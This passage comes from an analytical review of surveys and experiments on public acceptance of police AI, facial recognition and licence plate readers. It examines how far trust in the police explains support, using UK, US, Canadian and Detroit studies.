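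CENTRIC then described 32 situations and asked about acceptance, trust and the need for independent oversight in each. Acceptance was highest, at 62.4%, for identifying people who sexually exploit children, and lowest, at 27.4%, for an AI system that answers emergency calls and decides whether to send officers. Trust in the AI was 53.2% for protecting a child from exploitation and 26.3% for the emergency calls. If the two child protection figures refer to the same situation, as they seem to, acceptance exceeded trust by nine points there and by only one point for the calls. Acceptance seems to exceed trust most where the police could prevent the worst harm.

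The highest trust score was only 54.5%, for a system that orders police uniforms and seems unlikely to harm anyone. So when about half of a sample doesn't express trust in some police use of AI, part of the reason may be a general wariness of AI or a habit of choosing the neutral answer, rather than a specific fear of what officers will do.

The public's strongest concern was that officers would blame the AI when something went wrong. Three-quarters of respondents (75.5%) wanted a mandatory accountability process before the police deploy an AI system, and fewer than 20% thought there was enough accountability now. People wanted independent oversight even for uses they liked. For example, 62.1% wanted it for a tool that distinguishes real images of child abuse from generated ones. When CENTRIC asked what would give them trust, 40.0% said effective accountability would to a considerable or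 very high degree, and 38.5% said the same of close monitoring. Only 30.4% said the same of explaining and justifying the AI, which suggests that better explanations may not be enough.

CENTRIC also remarks that support for police AI does not seem directly linked to trust in the police across the nations and regions of the UK. We can infer little about individuals from this, because trust barely differed between the four nations, ranging from 56.0% in Wales to 59.3% in Northern Ireland.

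### Americans, Canadians and others

Ritchie and colleagues also put their 2020 questions to about 1,000 people each in Australia and the United States. Americans trusted the police least to use facial recognition responsibly: 53% did, compared with 60% of Australians and 63% of the British. Yet Americans were the most willing to let the police use it to track citizens, at 32%, compared with 20% in Australia and 24% in Britain. They were the least comfortable with watchlist searches, at 71%, compared with 78% and 79% in the other two countries. In all three countries, comfort with watchlist searches exceeded trust by 17 or 18 points.

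Random answers may explain part of the apparent link between low trust in the police and support for sweeping surveillance. On each of these questions, the American figure is closer to 50% than the British one, as we would expect if some Americans had clicked at random on a scale whose upper half counts as "yes". If 28% had done so and the rest had answered like the British, 71% would have been comfortable with watchlist searches and 31% would have accepted tracking, which is almost what the survey found for Americans. All the American respondents came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and the researchers discarded an Indian sample from the same site because they doubted its quality. They ran checks on the other samples, so 28% is probably too high. Even that much random clicking would have lowered trust only to 59%, while the actual American figure was 53%.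 The finding that Americans trust the police less therefore looks more reliable than the finding that they are more willing to accept tracking.

In an older comparison, unlike in the British polls, trust exceeded acceptance. Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Recognition*, surveyed 6,633 internet users in 2019 and asked whether they accepted facial recognition "in public", without mentioning the police or any purpose. Half of the Chinese respondents accepted it, as did 39% in the UK, 37% in Germany and 35% in the US. More people in each country trusted their government's institutions at least somewhat, with 85% doing so in China, 47% in the UK, 55% in Germany and 52% in the US. The Chinese trust figure may be too high, since people there have reason to be careful about what they tell a stranger about the government.

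The most unexpected results come from Canada, where black and Indigenous people have long experienced discriminatory policing and might be expected to be hostile to police AI. Samuels-Wortley, Wortley and Blair (2026), in *Divergent Perspectives*, surveyed 2,014 adults in May 2025, with extra black and Indigenous respondents to allow comparisons between groups. In the table, "support" means strongly or somewhat supporting police AI, and "confident" means being confident or very confident that Canadian police were taking the steps needed to be transparent and ethical about AI.

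| Group | Respondents | Support police AI | Confident in the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 90 | 62% | 42% |
| Black | 193 | 60% | 34% |
| Asian | 122 | 50% | 26% |
| Other racialised groups | 122 | 50% | 26% |
| White | 1,323 | 46% | 23% |
| Indigenous | 164 | 29% | 19% |

Black and South Asian Canadians supported police AI more than white Canadians did, and Indigenous people supported it much less. But in Britain, the Home Office found that black respondents were more likely than others to oppose facial recognition. The surveys covered different tools as well as different countries, since the Canadian question was about AI of every kind.

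But the groups fall in the same order in both columns, so the surprise is mainly which groups had confidence in the police, and less how confidence relates to support. Support exceeded confidence in every group, by 10 points among Indigenous people and by 20 or more among the rest. Samuels-Wortley and colleagues suggest that black Canadians may hope for more consistent treatment from technology than from officers' discretion, but they did not test this or adjust for age, region or previous contact with the police. The South Asian figures come from only 90 respondents and could be off by ten points.

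Support was high, but many respondents were still concerned. Asked about software that predicts which individuals will commit crimes, 51% of black respondents were concerned or very concerned, compared with 39% of white respondents. Samuels-Wortley and colleagues say that a majority of both black and Indigenous people felt this way, but their figures for Indigenous people add up to just under 48%.

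### How the question changes the answer

The gap in the Canadian survey depends on whether the 35% of respondents who chose the middle answer, "somewhat confident", are counted as confident in the police, and neither choice is clearly wrong. The table does not count them, so 47% of all respondents supported police AI while only 25% were confident in the police, which puts acceptance 23 points ahead. If they are counted, trust rises to about 60%, some 12 points ahead of acceptance.

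Support was just as easy to change. Before asking anything about police AI, the researchers defined it as "smart computer programs" that help to solve problems and may help the police prevent crime, a fairly flattering description. When they later mentioned the argument that AI would cost the police more than it saved, support dropped from 47% to 36%.

General questions and specific ones can even give opposite results. The Police Foundation's *Polling Headlines* (2026) reports that only 33% of Londoners supported the police using AI "generally", while 40% opposed it. Support was 60% or more for almost all the particular uses described, except predicting which individuals will offend, supporting judges' decisions and replacing staff. About half of Londoners trusted the Metropolitan Police, so acceptance was well below trust on the general question but above it on most of the specific ones.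 General wording alone can't explain the 33% figure, because CENTRIC also asked about police AI in general terms a year earlier and found 61% support. Its sample covered the whole UK, and opinion may also have shifted in between.

The same poll found that 81% of Londoners supported the police adopting "new technology". The word "AI" seems to put people off, though much less so when it is mentioned as part of a useful task.

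Survey questions about live facial recognition often state its purpose. In *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* (2026), Ipsos asked 970 adults about the government's plan for 40 more vans, telling them that the vans would scan faces "to identify wanted criminals". Almost no one who passes the vans is wanted, and a respondent who objected for that reason had to set the description aside.

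Acceptance figures also depend on the response scale. The Home Office reports that 88% found it acceptable to use live recognition to locate suspects, but this includes 29% who thought it only "sometimes" acceptable. The other 59% thought it always or usually acceptable, including 24% who thought it always acceptable. Of the 306 people who answered "never", 54% said it would be acceptable for murder when given a list of offences, and only 30% still said it was never acceptable.

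Place also had a large effect, with 81% accepting live recognition in airports and 37% in residential streets. In the same sample, 69% trusted the police, so acceptance exceeded trust for airports and fell far below it for residential streets. *Public perceptions of facial recognition use by police in Canada*, a survey of the Toronto area, similarly found that people were mostly comfortable with facial recognition for serious incidents but not for minor incidents or general surveillance.

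In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, surveyed 4,109 adults about facial recognition. Later writers have cited the survey for 70% support for police use, 67% comfort with searches of a police database, and 49% support given appropriate safeguards. Readers would form quite different ideas of British opinion at the time depending on which figure they saw.

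Poll sponsors have an interest in which results people see. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reported a London poll commissioned by a facial verification company. In it, 70% supported some police use of facial recognition, and two-thirds worried about errors leading to the arrest of innocent people. Either figure could have made the headline, and many respondents must have given both answers. The civil liberties group Liberty commissioned its own polling and stressed public unease in *Britons say Government getting it wrong on privacy* (2026).

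American polls on licence plate readers show that acceptance can also fall well short of half. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) found that a majority opposed police use of Flock's cameras, after news reports that officers had misused them. The National Policing Institute, an American research body, got much the same result in an opt-in online survey of 1,435 adults that did not use the brand name. According to Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026), just over 54% opposed plate readers in their communities and 34.6% supported them. Among people who put their own police in the top third for fairness and respect, 31.6% were still opposed, which a poll that asked only about trust would have missed.

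The institute also asked what should happen to existing programmes. Only a third would end them, so at least a fifth of the sample opposed plate readers but did not want to scrap existing ones. Tom, by contrast, tells pollsters he is comfortable with the cameras but would remove them if he could. Most of the people who would keep the readers wanted new restrictions on them. Of the whole sample, 44.8% chose that option and 15.6% would leave the programmes as they are.

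## What the theory predicts about police technology, and the tests

Procedural justice theory is about how officials treat people face to face, so applying it to police technology requires deriving predictions. Four seem to follow. Researchers have proposed versions of three, and the other, about support without trust, is an inference.

### Four predictions

People who trust the police should be more willing to let them use new tools. Sunshine and Tyler's findings on extra police powers in New York are consistent with this. Hobson and colleagues hypothesized that the same is true of algorithms. They suggested that few people know how a police algorithm works, so people use their trust in the police as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, for judging it.

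Procedural justice theory predicts that public acceptance depends more on how the police behave than on the results they get. Tyler and others have long said this about policing in general, and Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford (2020) reached a similar conclusion about facial recognition. It is less clear whether this applies to software that makes decisions. Hobson and colleagues expected success to matter more when an algorithm had made the decision than when an officer had. People may be less forgiving of software's failures because they can't excuse it for meaning well, as they might an officer.

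Trust in the police should ease worries about privacy. Someone who expects the police to delete her picture as promised has less reason to mind being photographed. Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues (2020), in *Live facial recognition*, reported that Londoners who trusted the police more were less worried about privacy.

The theory implies that support from people who distrust the police should be fragile, though none of the studies below set out to test this. If trust is what makes people forgive failures, Des, who doesn't trust the police, should stop supporting the cameras when they lead officers to the wrong man. He should also want outside checks before he agrees to the cameras. People who see the police as legitimate are more likely to help them, so Des's support should bring the police little cooperation. Ruth may ring them with a name after seeing a wanted poster, while Des would be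 content to leave identification to the camera.

### Privacy, trust and fear of crime

The 2020 study used a survey of 1,092 Londoners, originally done for the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor. Just under 60% found live facial recognition acceptable, according to LSE's *Support for increased police powers depends on public trust* (2020). Bradford and colleagues then examined which attitudes predicted acceptance.

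Concern about privacy was the most important predictor of whether people accepted the cameras. People who thought the police were trustworthy and legitimate were more likely to accept them, and these views, especially about legitimacy, seemed to ease the concern about privacy. Views of the police also predicted acceptance much better than concern about crime did. Yesberg and colleagues infer that trust in the people using the technology matters more than what they use it for.

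The comparison doesn't fully support that inference, because people can worry about crime without believing that facial recognition reduces it. To compare the police with the purpose of the technology, the researchers would need to know how well people thought the technology worked.

Yesberg and colleagues write that trust served to "allay or possibly circumvent" people's privacy concerns. If trust allays them, people who trust the police worry less about being scanned. If it circumvents them, they worry just as much and accept the cameras anyway. The difference would matter after a scandal, because people who still had objections could start acting on them as soon as they stopped trusting the police.

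Both interpretations assume that trust comes first. But the survey asked people about everything at one time, and a relaxed attitude to authority could make someone both trust the police and care little about being scanned. The published abstract's wording, that trust and legitimacy "seem to" relieve the concern, is suitably cautious. Other research supports the importance of privacy more clearly than that of trust. *Public perceptions about the police's use of facial recognition technologies* (2025) found that privacy and familiarity with the technology were critical in explaining people's attitudes to it.

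### Officer or algorithm

An experiment can separate these influences better than a survey, and Hobson and colleagues ran one online in November 2020. They recruited 642 people in the UK, of whom 68% were women and 55% were under 35. A few months earlier, the government had withdrawn A-level grades in England after an outcry over an algorithm that downgraded almost 40% of them. This may have made participants warier of algorithms than usual.

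Each participant read one of eight short stories, which differed in three ways. In half of them, a police sergeant saw some men acting suspiciously and had to decide whether to stop and search them. In the others, an inspector had to decide whether to send more officers to a crime hot spot, leaving fewer for other areas. The officer relied either on his own knowledge and experience or on a new algorithm. He always chose to act, and the action either worked or failed. The search turned up either items that could be used in a crime or nothing, and the extra officers either cut crime in the area by 16% or left it unchanged.

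Participants then rated the decision and gave their views on police use of algorithms in general. Hobson and colleagues combined the answers into separate scores for trust in the decision, its perceived fairness, and support for police algorithms. Each score averages about zero, so a negative score means a below-average rating, which may still be favourable.

People trusted the decision less if the officer used an algorithm (an average of −0.156, against 0.155 for the officer's own judgment). Yet people who had read about an algorithm were more supportive of police algorithms afterwards (0.093, against −0.092). This looks like a small version of the gap between acceptance and trust, but the pattern changes when we separate the two kinds of decision.

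| Decision | Made with | Trust in the decision | Fairness of the decision | Support for police algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and search | Officer's judgment | 0.122 | −0.055 | −0.281 |
| Stop and search | Algorithm | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.099 |
| Patrols | Officer's judgment | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Patrols | Algorithm | −0.414 | −0.123 | 0.088 |

The algorithm lowered trust only for patrols, where it did not change support, and raised support only for the stop and search, where it did not change trust. So the overall averages combine two separate effects, and no group of participants both lost trust and gained support.

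The support scores are also odd, because three of the four averages are almost identical and the exception is the group that read about a sergeant using his own judgment. People in the officer groups read a short summary of how the police use algorithms before answering questions about them. Perhaps an algorithm that picks people to search sounds worse in a summary than in a story with a sergeant in it. If so, the stories about algorithms mainly spared readers a bad first impression rather than increasing their support. Hobson and colleagues instead argue that seeing an algorithm used successfully makes people more accepting of it.

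For patrols, support held up after a large fall in trust. This is less surprising given that the trust score measured different things in different groups. People who had read about an inspector's own decision were rating the inspector's judgment, and could rate it highly without having any opinion of algorithms.

Hobson and colleagues' results do not support the general claim in their abstract that people see a decision as less fair when an algorithm makes it. Across all the stories, the difference in perceived fairness was tiny (−0.035 against 0.034) and not statistically significant. The algorithm seemed less fair for patrols and, if anything, slightly fairer for the stop and search.

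The result of the decision mattered more than who made it. Success raised trust by 0.46 points and the use of an officer's own judgment raised it by 0.31. Part of this is built into the measure, because the trust questions asked whether the officer had dealt with the situation effectively, and people would naturally be more inclined to say so if crime had fallen. The fairness questions avoid that problem, since they asked whether the decision was impartial and unbiased. Still, people rated successful decisions as fairer by about 0.21 points. (The paper prints the two averages as 1.07 and −1.07, but the scores for the eight groups imply 0.107 and −0.107.)

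People thought the sergeant had been less biased when he found something on the men he searched, although his reasons for searching them were the same either way. Their judgment of the process depended on the result, which complicates the claim that process outweighs results. In a survey, they would look like people who cared about fairness, and nobody would see that the result had shaped their idea of it.

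The data also did not support Hobson and colleagues' prediction that a bad result would damage trust more when an algorithm was involved. Failure reduced trust by about 0.48 points for officers and 0.44 for algorithms, a difference well within what chance could produce.

### Trust as a mental shortcut

Hobson and colleagues next analysed only the 320 people who had read about an algorithm, using a path model to estimate how much of the effect of a successful result on support passed through trust and fairness. Success made people trust the decision more (by 0.549 standard deviations) and see it as fairer (by 0.255). Trust and fairness predicted support for police algorithms, with weights of 0.377 and 0.277. Once the model included both, success had no remaining effect on support (−0.005). About three-quarters of the effect passed through trust and the rest through fairness, calculated by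 multiplying the weights along each path.

Hobson and colleagues take this as a sign that people do use trust as a shortcut, but the evidence is rather indirect. They randomly assigned the result of the decision but not participants' trust in it, so people who already liked technology may have rated both the decision and police algorithms highly. The trust score also concerned one decision by a fictional officer. It did not measure people's existing trust in the police, which the shortcut is supposed to rely on.

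A better test would be whether trust predicts support more strongly among people who know less about the technology. *Predictors of public support for AI in policing*, by Guler, Kula and Boke, comes closest among recent work to having the right measures. They surveyed 583 people in three north-eastern American states and found that confidence in the police and knowledge of AI both predicted support for police AI. But these are separate effects, which don't show whether confidence matters less as knowledge increases.

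In the same study, people's feelings about AI predicted their support for police AI, but their beliefs about AI did not. This suggests that people don't form their views on police AI mainly by reasoning from what they know about it, which is consistent with a shortcut. That shortcut need not be trust in the police, since someone can simply find AI exciting or creepy. Guler and colleagues also found that support for police funding predicted support for police AI, and they warn that a survey taken at one time can't show cause and effect.

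### A sheriff and the FBI

The strongest test of whether trust increases support is an American experiment that varied which agency would use the tool. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,198 people between November 2021 and January 2022, weighting the sample to match likely voters. Each respondent read that either their local sheriff or the FBI was considering a new AI tool, which would either predict where crime was likely or review cases for signs of misconduct by officers. Half also read that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to make full use of the tool. Every version mentioned critics who thought such tools could make errors and invade people's privacy.

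People trusted the sheriff to use the tool responsibly more than they trusted the FBI, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. But they supported the sheriff's plan only 0.07 points more than the FBI's, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Average support was slightly below the midpoint for both plans, at 2.84 for the sheriff's and 2.76 for the FBI's.

If the change of agency affected support only by changing trust, then each extra point of trust raised support by about 0.27 points (0.073 divided by 0.267), though the true value could be anything from about zero to almost 0.6. The assumption could also be wrong. Some people may trust their sheriff more but think the FBI has better uses for the tool, which would hide part of the effect of trust. Even so, the experiment suggests that raising trust increases support less than the survey differences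 between trusting and distrusting people would lead us to expect.

Willingness to help rose more than support did. People who read about the sheriff were more willing than those who read about the FBI to pay higher taxes for the tool (by 0.14 points) and to share their personal data to make it more accurate (by 0.12). About 42% of those who read about the FBI strongly opposed contributing taxes and data, compared with 35% of those who read about the sheriff. This is some evidence that cooperation depends on trust more than acceptance does. But nobody had to pay anything, and Schiff and colleagues did not compare supporters who trusted the agency with supporters who did not.

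The party differences are harder to reconcile with the theory. Democrats rated the police about 16 points lower than Republicans on a 100-point scale, yet they were more supportive of both police tools. Among strong partisans, average support for predictive policing was 2.99 for Democrats and 2.70 for Republicans, and average support for the tool that looked for officer misconduct was 3.08 and 2.58. One might expect Democrats to welcome a check on the police, but the theory doesn't explain why people who like the police less would be more supportive of software used to direct patrols.

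The party that looks more favourable to police technology may depend on which technology researchers ask about. In a separate American experiment, Anna Gunderson of the University of Texas at Austin found that facial recognition received more support than general AI tools, particularly among white and Republican respondents.

The statement that the agency lacked expertise had almost no effect on trust (−0.02) or support (0.02), even though it gave readers a direct reason to doubt that the agency could use the tool well. Trust in this experiment was therefore a poor guide to trustworthiness. Readers may have relied on the agency's general reputation and ignored evidence about this case, or they may have skimmed past the statement, which was a single sentence at the end of the text.

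Schiff and colleagues also cite an experiment in which simply mentioning licence plate readers significantly lowered the trust expressed by people who already trusted the police a good deal. So the police may lose trust by using a tool, even if they needed trust to get people to accept it.

### Beliefs about the technology

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned a survey of 3,216 adults in February 2025. Overall, 63% were comfortable with police use of facial recognition. The survey report also compares levels of comfort among people with opposing views.

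| View | Comfortable among those who hold it | Comfortable among those who hold the opposite view |
|---|---|---|
| Society benefits from police use of facial recognition | 82% | 11% |
| The technology is accurate | 83% | 30% |
| It is a helpful and necessary tool for public safety | 74% | 22% |
| Positive view of the police | 81% | 34% |
| It affects civil liberties and infringes privacy | 56% | 80% |

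People who view the police positively are much more comfortable with the technology (a difference of 47 points), as the theory implies. But the difference is larger between people who do and don't believe that the technology benefits society (71 points) or that it is accurate (53 points). Yesberg and colleagues concluded from the London survey that people care more about who uses the technology, although that survey did not measure beliefs about results like these.

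We shouldn't read too much into the order of the gaps. Someone who is uncomfortable with police facial recognition is unlikely to say that society benefits from it, so the question about benefits may only restate the one about comfort. Only 9% of respondents denied that society benefits, which makes them an unusually hostile group to compare with everyone else. The ICO also reports each view separately. People who like the police probably also tend to think that police technology works, so the table can't show which view matters more.

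The ICO's summary lists worries about civil liberties, privacy and police over-reliance on the technology as the strongest predictors of discomfort. But the report later describes the effect of worries about civil liberties as limited, and the table supports the later description. More than half of the people who thought that facial recognition infringes privacy were comfortable with it. The published percentages don't show whether these people's trust outweighed their concerns, as Yesberg and colleagues suggest, or whether they thought that catching criminals was worth the loss of privacy.

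Comfort was similar among people who had reported a crime, people who had been arrested or convicted, and people with no contact with the criminal justice system. According to the theory, encounters shape trust and trust shapes support, so we might expect comfort to differ between these groups. But the ICO asked only whether people had had contact, and the theory is about how officers treated them.

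The theory does better on operator-initiated recognition, where an officer decides to photograph someone. It was the least popular use in the survey, at 61%, and members of the ICO's focus groups worried about "bad apples" in the police. People became more comfortable with it once they had more information about the legal grounds for using it. They could picture an officer with power over someone in the street, the situation procedural justice theory is about. *Camera or cop*, a study of how police and cameras enforce the ban on using a phone at the wheel, found that drivers thought the police were fairer than cameras, particularly at listening and being polite, although the differences were small to moderate.

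### Support with conditions

People attach conditions to their support. The Police Foundation's *New research* (2026) describes three focus groups held in London in June 2026. Many participants were frustrated with everyday policing, but most wanted the police to use more technology, provided it was effective, proportionate and accountable. The Police Foundation's *A safer city through technology?* (2026) adds that participants were more comfortable with CCTV, drones and licence plate readers, which they understood better or were used to, than with live facial recognition and AI.

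These conditions seem to match the prediction about support without trust, but people who trust the police may set the same ones. In the ICO survey, 81% of respondents wanted officers to check matches themselves, and 91% thought that every force should follow the same rules. Those majorities must include most of the people with a positive view of the police. So we can't identify the supporters who lack trust by their conditions. We would need to know whether Des would withdraw his support if the police broke the conditions while Ruth would not.

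Some people also care less about process than the theory suggests. Given a choice between effectiveness and transparency, 61% of the ICO's respondents chose effectiveness and accepted that the police might not always tell the public when they were using facial recognition. But the choice may be artificial, because the 2025 study *Public confidence in the police* found that the distinction between effectiveness and fairness largely disappears when people talk about policing in their own words. Focus groups put making an effort to investigate crimes in the same category as being open about decisions. A victim whose burglary nobody investigates may well feel both that the police have failed and that they have treated her with contempt.

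There is little evidence on whether support collapses after a failure. In Hobson and colleagues' experiment, people who read about an algorithm failing were less supportive of police algorithms than those who read about one succeeding (−0.034 against 0.220), but about as supportive as people who read only about officers. The failures were a search that found nothing and a patrol that didn't reduce crime, both much less serious than a wrongful arrest. The researchers also didn't report separate results for participants who already distrusted the police, the group the prediction is about.

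### Supporters the theory doesn't account for

In nearly all of these surveys, people who trust the police more are also more likely to support the technology. The theory explains this well enough, although the experiments leave more doubt about how much of the relationship is causal. The theory explains much less about how many people support a tool when they have little or no trust in the police.

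Too many people who distrust the police accept the technology for careless answers to explain it. In the ICO survey, a third of people with a negative view of the police were comfortable with facial recognition, a similar proportion to that among the Home Office's respondents who did not trust the police at all. The proportion can be higher when a question names a popular purpose. In survey results from late 2022 on the London Datastore, the city's public data site, 80% supported the Metropolitan Police using live facial recognition to identify serious criminals, and 82% supported using it to find people wanted by the courts. People who disagreed that the force could be trusted were about 25 points less likely to support the technology. If that gap is measured against the average Londoner, like the other gaps in the same results, more than half of this group still supported it.

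Procedural justice theory allows for sources of support other than trust, and a model in which trust is one influence among several fits the data quite well. But on this reading, the theory predicts only that Des, who trusts the police less than Ruth does, should be less keen on the cameras than she is, and doesn't explain why he wants them at all.

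## Why people who distrust the police still support the tools

Des distrusts the police but wants the cameras because somebody robbed his mother. Other people could hold the same position for different reasons. At least seven explanations are plausible, and most surveys can't distinguish them because each would lead a person to answer "yes" to the same question. The explanations lead to different predictions about who will support the tools and what would change their minds.

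### Catching serious criminals

The simplest explanation is that people want dangerous offenders caught and think the tools will help. Someone who thinks officers are rude or prejudiced may still expect them to arrest a rapist once a camera has found him. If this is right, support should rise with the seriousness of the crime and with confidence that the tool works. Supporters who distrust the police should also mostly doubt officers' fairness rather than their competence, since the tools would help little if officers were incompetent.

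The evidence strongly supports the prediction about serious crime. In the National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, the American survey described earlier, 88.3% of respondents accepted using plate readers to find missing or abducted children, and 17.7% accepted using them to monitor protests. Since 54% opposed the readers in general, more than two in five must have opposed them but still accepted them for finding missing children. General trust in the police can't explain the 70-point difference, because the same people answered both questions, although they may trust officers more to find a child than to monitor a protest.

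British respondents also seem willing to give up some privacy for results. In a February 2026 Ipsos poll, 53% would accept less privacy in public if it helped the police catch more criminals, while 24% put ordinary citizens' privacy first. Another 17% said that facial recognition would not help to reduce crime. The most popular option assumed that the police would catch more criminals, which made it easier to choose. In the United States, Navigator Research found that a majority thought privacy rights outweighed safety concerns when it came to Flock's cameras, after news stories about officers spying on former partners and searching for a woman who had travelled for an abortion.

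People's expectation that the tools will help can explain their support even if that expectation is mistaken. King's College London's *Public perceptions of crime at odds with reality, study finds* (2026) reports that Britons consistently overestimate how dangerous their country is. Fear of crime may therefore lead some people to expect too much of the cameras. But the London survey in the previous section found that concern about crime predicted acceptance much less well than views of the police did, so fear alone probably doesn't explain much of the support.

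Nobody seems to have tested the prediction about fairness and competence. The Home Office and the ICO compared support among people with different overall views of the police, but an overall view doesn't show whether a person thinks officers are biased or incompetent. A simpler test would be to show distrustful supporters some poor results, such as the rail police's scans of more than 500,000 faces without an arrest. Those who still wanted the cameras would probably have some reason other than expecting them to work.

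### A check on biased officers

Some people may support the tools *because* they distrust the police. An officer chooses whom to look at, while a live facial recognition camera compares every face with the same list. If so, support should be highest among people who expect officers to be prejudiced. It should also be higher for tools that take decisions away from officers than for tools that don't, such as the phone app officers use to photograph someone in the street.

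Some evidence supports this. Black Canadians supported police AI more than white Canadians did. In Hobson and colleagues' study, readers rated an algorithmic stop and search as slightly fairer than one based on a sergeant's judgment. American Democrats rated the police lower than Republicans did but were more supportive of predictive software.

But if this were the main reason for support, support would rise at some point as trust fell. In the Home Office's survey, support fell with each drop in trust, and black respondents were more likely than others to oppose facial recognition. The questionnaire for *Public Attitudes to Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology* listed the removal of human bias and greater accuracy than police officers as possible benefits, but respondents chose catching criminals and finding missing people more often than either.

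The argument also depends on what people think the camera replaces. Officers still decide where to park the van, whose faces go on the watchlist and whether to approach the person the software has picked out. Someone who expects prejudice from them has good reason to ask about all three decisions. The ICO found that most people want officers to check the machine's matches. A person who wants this check can still hope that the camera will make officers a little fairer, but they are relying on the officers too.

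### Better than nothing in Detroit

People may also support a tool they doubt because nobody is offering them anything else. The most detailed evidence comes from Detroit, where the city and its police department launched Project Green Light in 2016. Businesses such as gas stations and liquor stores pay for cameras and a flashing green light, and in return they get priority when they call the police. The cameras send pictures to the police department's Real-Time Crime Center and its facial recognition system. By 2024 the project had more than 900 sites.

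*Perceptions of Policing Surveillance Technologies in Detroit* (Lu, Moy and colleagues, 2024) combines a survey from the summer of 2022 with more than two years of fieldwork. The survey went to an existing panel of residents and to 6,800 randomly chosen addresses, and 2,339 people completed it. The researchers analysed 1,908 responses after removing people who did not give their gender, race, age or income, and a handful who did not identify as a man or a woman. About 70% of these respondents were black and 71.5% were women. The response rate was only 9.3% among newly invited people, compared with 67.2% among the existing panel.

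The researchers asked respondents how Green Light cameras at a local business would affect their sense of safety, and how having more of the cameras in the neighbourhood would affect it. They scored "less safe" as 1, "no effect" as 2 and "more safe" as 3. Black respondents averaged 2.51 for businesses and 2.56 for the neighbourhood, compared with 2.43 and 2.44 for everyone else. Both differences are statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 and 0.21 standard deviations.

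By a rough estimate from the averages and standard deviations, about 59% of black respondents would have felt safer with more cameras in the neighbourhood, and 3% would have felt less safe. Among other respondents, about 50% would have felt safer and 6% less safe. The rest of both groups expected no effect.

These questions are about feeling safe, and a camera can make someone feel safer without her approving of it. Businesses with a green light also get a quicker response from the police, so the light may reassure people for reasons that have little to do with the camera. On the question about facial recognition in police investigations, the average level of comfort was 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 4, exactly the midpoint, and black and other respondents did not differ significantly. Age also worked in opposite directions on the two subjects. Among black women, those aged 60 and over felt safest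 with the cameras, while those under 40 were the most comfortable with facial recognition. (The paper's summary says that older black women were the more comfortable with facial recognition, which contradicts its own figures.)

The fieldwork helps explain what the survey answers might mean. The researchers held interviews, focus groups and workshops with 22 residents of the city's Eastside, whom they met through two community organisations. All were black, 19 were women, and their average age was 61, so they resembled the people who felt safest in the survey. Most had household incomes below $30,000.

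Hardly any of these residents seem to have thought the cameras would protect them. One said a camera would not save anybody from a person with a gun or knife, though it might help catch that person later. Many also knew that facial recognition makes more mistakes with black faces, and Detroit had already had wrongful arrests after false matches. One resident in their late 60s put the system's accuracy below 70% and would not trust a match unless a person had looked at it, but expected the problems to be gone by the time a grandson turned 20. Others took the spending on cameras as a sign that the city was finally paying attention to them, and one said, "I'd rather have them than not have them."

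Lu and colleagues call this reasoning "better than nothing" and argue that the survey results shouldn't count as public support. That goes a little too far, because someone who would rather have the cameras than not does accept them, and would probably be annoyed if the city took them away. But the interviews suggest that this acceptance depends on what else is available. The president of one block club wanted a dog park, somewhere for children to play basketball and a community garden. The survey questions that Lu and colleagues analysed did not offer a choice between cameras and anything else, so the answers could not show how many respondents felt the same way.

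If scarcity explains why people who distrust the police support the tools, that support should be concentrated in places with high crime and poor services. It should also fall sharply when people can choose between cameras and something else that costs the same, such as better street lighting or a youth club. If most residents still chose the cameras, scarcity would be a poor explanation.

Lu and colleagues did not analyse trust in the police, so we don't know whether the people who felt safer were the ones who distrusted officers. The 22 residents were much older on average than the survey respondents and came from one part of the city, so the two groups may have reasoned differently. The first author, who did most of the fieldwork and the initial coding, had taken part in local organising against surveillance and policing, and the paper is meant to help such campaigns. Residents may have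 been more willing to share their doubts with a critic of the cameras than with a pollster. Other researchers reviewed the coding and the community organisations checked the findings, which should have caught obvious misreadings, but they may all have shared the same outlook.

"Nothing" is also an exaggeration. In *Shifting from Surveillance-as-Safety to Safety-through-Noticing* (2023), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, Lu, Sannon and colleagues asked 11 middle-aged and older black residents of the Eastside to photograph how they kept themselves and their community safe. The residents relied largely on noticing things and on their ties with neighbours, but they lacked help from the city.

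### Resignation and dull compulsion

The best-known account of resignation like Tom's comes from research on online privacy. In 2019 the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow described "digital resignation", in which people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argued that companies encourage this feeling, for instance with vague, hard-to-read privacy policies. An earlier survey of about 1,500 Americans by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper had found that 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. Marketers had been treating people's willingness to hand over data as proof that they were happy with the exchange. A government could be making the same mistake if it treats people's comfort with cameras as an endorsement.

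Police cameras should produce at least as much resignation as websites do, since the high street is harder to avoid than a website. But people who are resigned in Draper and Turow's sense still want control, and many would presumably say so if a pollster asked, whereas Tom counts as a supporter only because his objection has faded. Resignation therefore better explains why opponents keep walking past the cameras than why people who distrust the police tell a survey that they support them.

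The older idea of "dull compulsion" is also a better explanation of obedience than of support. The phrase comes from Karl Marx, who wrote that once workers have no other way to make a living, the dull compulsion of economic relations keeps them in their place, and employers seldom need force. Criminologists have borrowed it for prisoners who follow the routine because they can't imagine doing anything else. Tankebe has raised a related worry about surveys of police legitimacy, since people who say they have a duty to obey may only mean that they have no choice. But people answering an anonymous online survey can oppose a tool as easily as support it, so resignation and dull compulsion should mostly produce neutral answers. This fits the Home Office's finding that nearly a third of the people who didn't trust the police at all neither supported nor opposed facial recognition.

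In the American plate reader survey, many opponents of the readers would still keep existing programmes. Some may be resigned to the readers because they assume that the cameras are there for good. Others may be attached to what is already there, because removing a working system feels like a loss even to people who would not have bought it.

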